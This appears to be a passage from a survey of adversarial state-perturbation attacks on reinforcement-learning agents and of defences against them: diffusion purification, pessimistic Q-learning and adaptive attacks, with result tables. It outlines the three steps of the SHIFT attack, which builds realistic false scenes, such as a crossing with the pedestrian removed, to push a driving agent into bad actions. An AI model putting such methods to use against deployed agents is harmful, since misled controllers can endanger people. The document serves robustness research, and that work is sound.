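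The method assumes that the attacker designs perturbations to fool only the policy. The researchers therefore expected any perturbations in the earlier frames to have little effect on the predictor, but an attacker who knows about the predictor could try to fool both. The defence also needs a reasonably predictable environment. A new enemy that appears at random would make even an unperturbed frame differ from the prediction. Such enemies also disrupted the video model used in the enchanting attack.

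### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion models can also remove a perturbation from an observation before the agent acts. DMBP reconstructs the true state from the perturbed observation and the agent's recent history. DP-DQN adds a diffusion purifier to a policy that already acts cautiously under uncertainty. Yamabe and colleagues note that one trained diffusion model can work with many policies, but running it before every action takes extra computation.

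Like prediction, purification should work whatever the attacker's aim, if it restores the true observation. Attacks within a norm budget often leave enough of the image intact to make this possible. In the Atari game Freeway, an undefended agent scored 34.1 without an attack, and a DP-DQN agent scored 29.0 when PGD could change each pixel by up to 15/255.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such defences look strong because these perturbations rarely change what an image shows. A budget of 15/255 makes a photograph of a crossing noisy, but the pedestrians are still there. Their attack, SHIFT, has no norm budget and uses a diffusion model to create a different, believable scene:

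1. Train the diffusion model on normal play to generate the next frame from the history.
2. While it generates a frame, push it towards images that would make the victim choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
3. Use an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs normal frames well and strange ones badly, to keep the image realistic.

SHIFT-O uses the true history, so it might remove a pedestrian and leave the rest of the street as it is. SHIFT-I uses the false history the agent has seen, so it can build an imaginary trip in which the car has already passed the crossing. The table gives average scores when the attacker interferes at every step. AirSim is a driving simulator, and CAR-DQN trains the Q-function to keep its largest errors small.

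| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN (smoothing) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN (diffusion) | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP (diffusion) | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

The undefended agent scores 40.3 in AirSim without an attack. SHIFT-I was more effective against the diffusion defences than SHIFT-O, probably because these defences use the agent's history to recover the true state, and SHIFT-I keeps that history consistent with the false state it presents.

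In Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN under SHIFT earned only about 40% less reward than an unattacked DQN, so the claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts rewards by more than half is too strong for that game. SHIFT also doesn't stay within a norm budget, so the results don't refute any guarantee these defences have within one, but they show that such a budget can exclude the most dangerous false observations.

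SHIFT's images also looked more realistic than those of other attacks, but Sun and colleagues measured realism partly with the same autoencoder that guides the attack, which gives SHIFT an advantage.

SHIFT is designed to lower the victim's reward. Replacing the victim's Q-function in step 2 with one for the attacker's goal would make it a targeted attack, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

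### Q-learning under perturbed observations

An agent can also accept that its observation may be false and act on the worst case. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the agent keeps a set of states it might really be in, called its belief. At each step, it does the following:

1. Discard every state that is too far from the new observation for the attacker's budget.
2. For each action, find the lowest Q-value among the remaining states.
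3. Take the action for which this lowest value is highest.
4. Work out where that action could lead from each remaining state, and use the results as the new belief.

The original method uses the same worst-case reasoning to compute the Q-function during training. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested whether the protection comes from the training or from the rule used at test time. If training were enough, the trained agent could use the ordinary greedy rule, which takes the highest-valued action and needs no belief.

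Their main test used a 5 by 5 grid, where each move subtracts 1 point, gold adds 10 and a bomb subtracts 10. Episodes last at most 1,000 moves, and the attacker can make the agent appear to be on a neighbouring square. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's worst result across 21 trained attackers and no attack.

| Training | Rule at test time | No attack | Attackers trained against that rule | Worst case |
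|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Under attack, ordinary targets | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Under attack, ordinary targets | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Under attack, worst-case targets | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Under attack, worst-case targets | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |

Training on perturbed observations helped very little by itself. Most of the protection came from the worst-case rule at test time, and worst-case targets during training added a smaller gain.

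The protection also greatly reduced the agent's performance on this grid. Without an attacker, the fully defended agent averaged −687, worse than its −435 under attack, so an attacker could often do the most harm by leaving the observations unchanged. The agent usually treated three or four squares as possible positions, often including one next to the bomb, and in about 70% of episodes it wandered until time ran out.

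The defence reduced the agent's reward without an attack much less on a continuous version of the grid with a relatively smaller budget. There, the defended agent earned 3.7 without an attack, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent. Under an attack that searched for the best false observation, the defended agent earned 2.0 and the ordinary agent −20.8.

The worst case here means the lowest value for the agent's own task, so the rule doesn't directly prevent a detour that reduces reward only slightly. The belief still limits the attacker, because the agent ignores any state it could not have reached.

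### Attacks fitted to the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that testing a defence has very little value unless the tests include attacks adapted to it. Some defences for agents have been tested against such attacks much more thoroughly than others.

Venkatesh and colleagues provide the clearest example of how much more damage attackers can do when they can see the agent's belief. Attackers that could see only the true state reduced the fully defended agent's return to −159, while attackers trained with access to the agent's belief as well reduced it to −435.

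Yamabe and colleagues also tested each defended arm with attacks that learn from the victim's reactions, including some that use its gradients. This is a fairly demanding test for ATLA, PA-ATLA, RAD, WocaR, SA-PPO and TDRT, but nobody designed an attack around a particular weakness, such as TDRT's fading penalty. An attack may also score low because it failed to learn. Against SA-PPO on window-close, BIA scored 21, while random noise scored 478. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that BIA's training can collapse when the victim is hard to steer.

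SHIFT had access to the victim's policy and all its defences, so it was a serious test of purification, but only against attacks that lower reward. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested another purifier, MimicDiffusion, against an attack that takes earlier steps into account. The purifier protected agents better than adversarial training did, but the attack still reduced their performance considerably.

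The frame-prediction detector depended on the attacker ignoring the predictor. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) similarly pairs a detector for abnormal observations with a denoiser that repairs them, but it also includes an adaptive attack that tries to fool the detector, the denoiser and the policy at the same time.

In some of these tests, the agent earned more reward under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the adaptive attack was not the strongest one available in those cases, and the defence may be weaker than it appeared.
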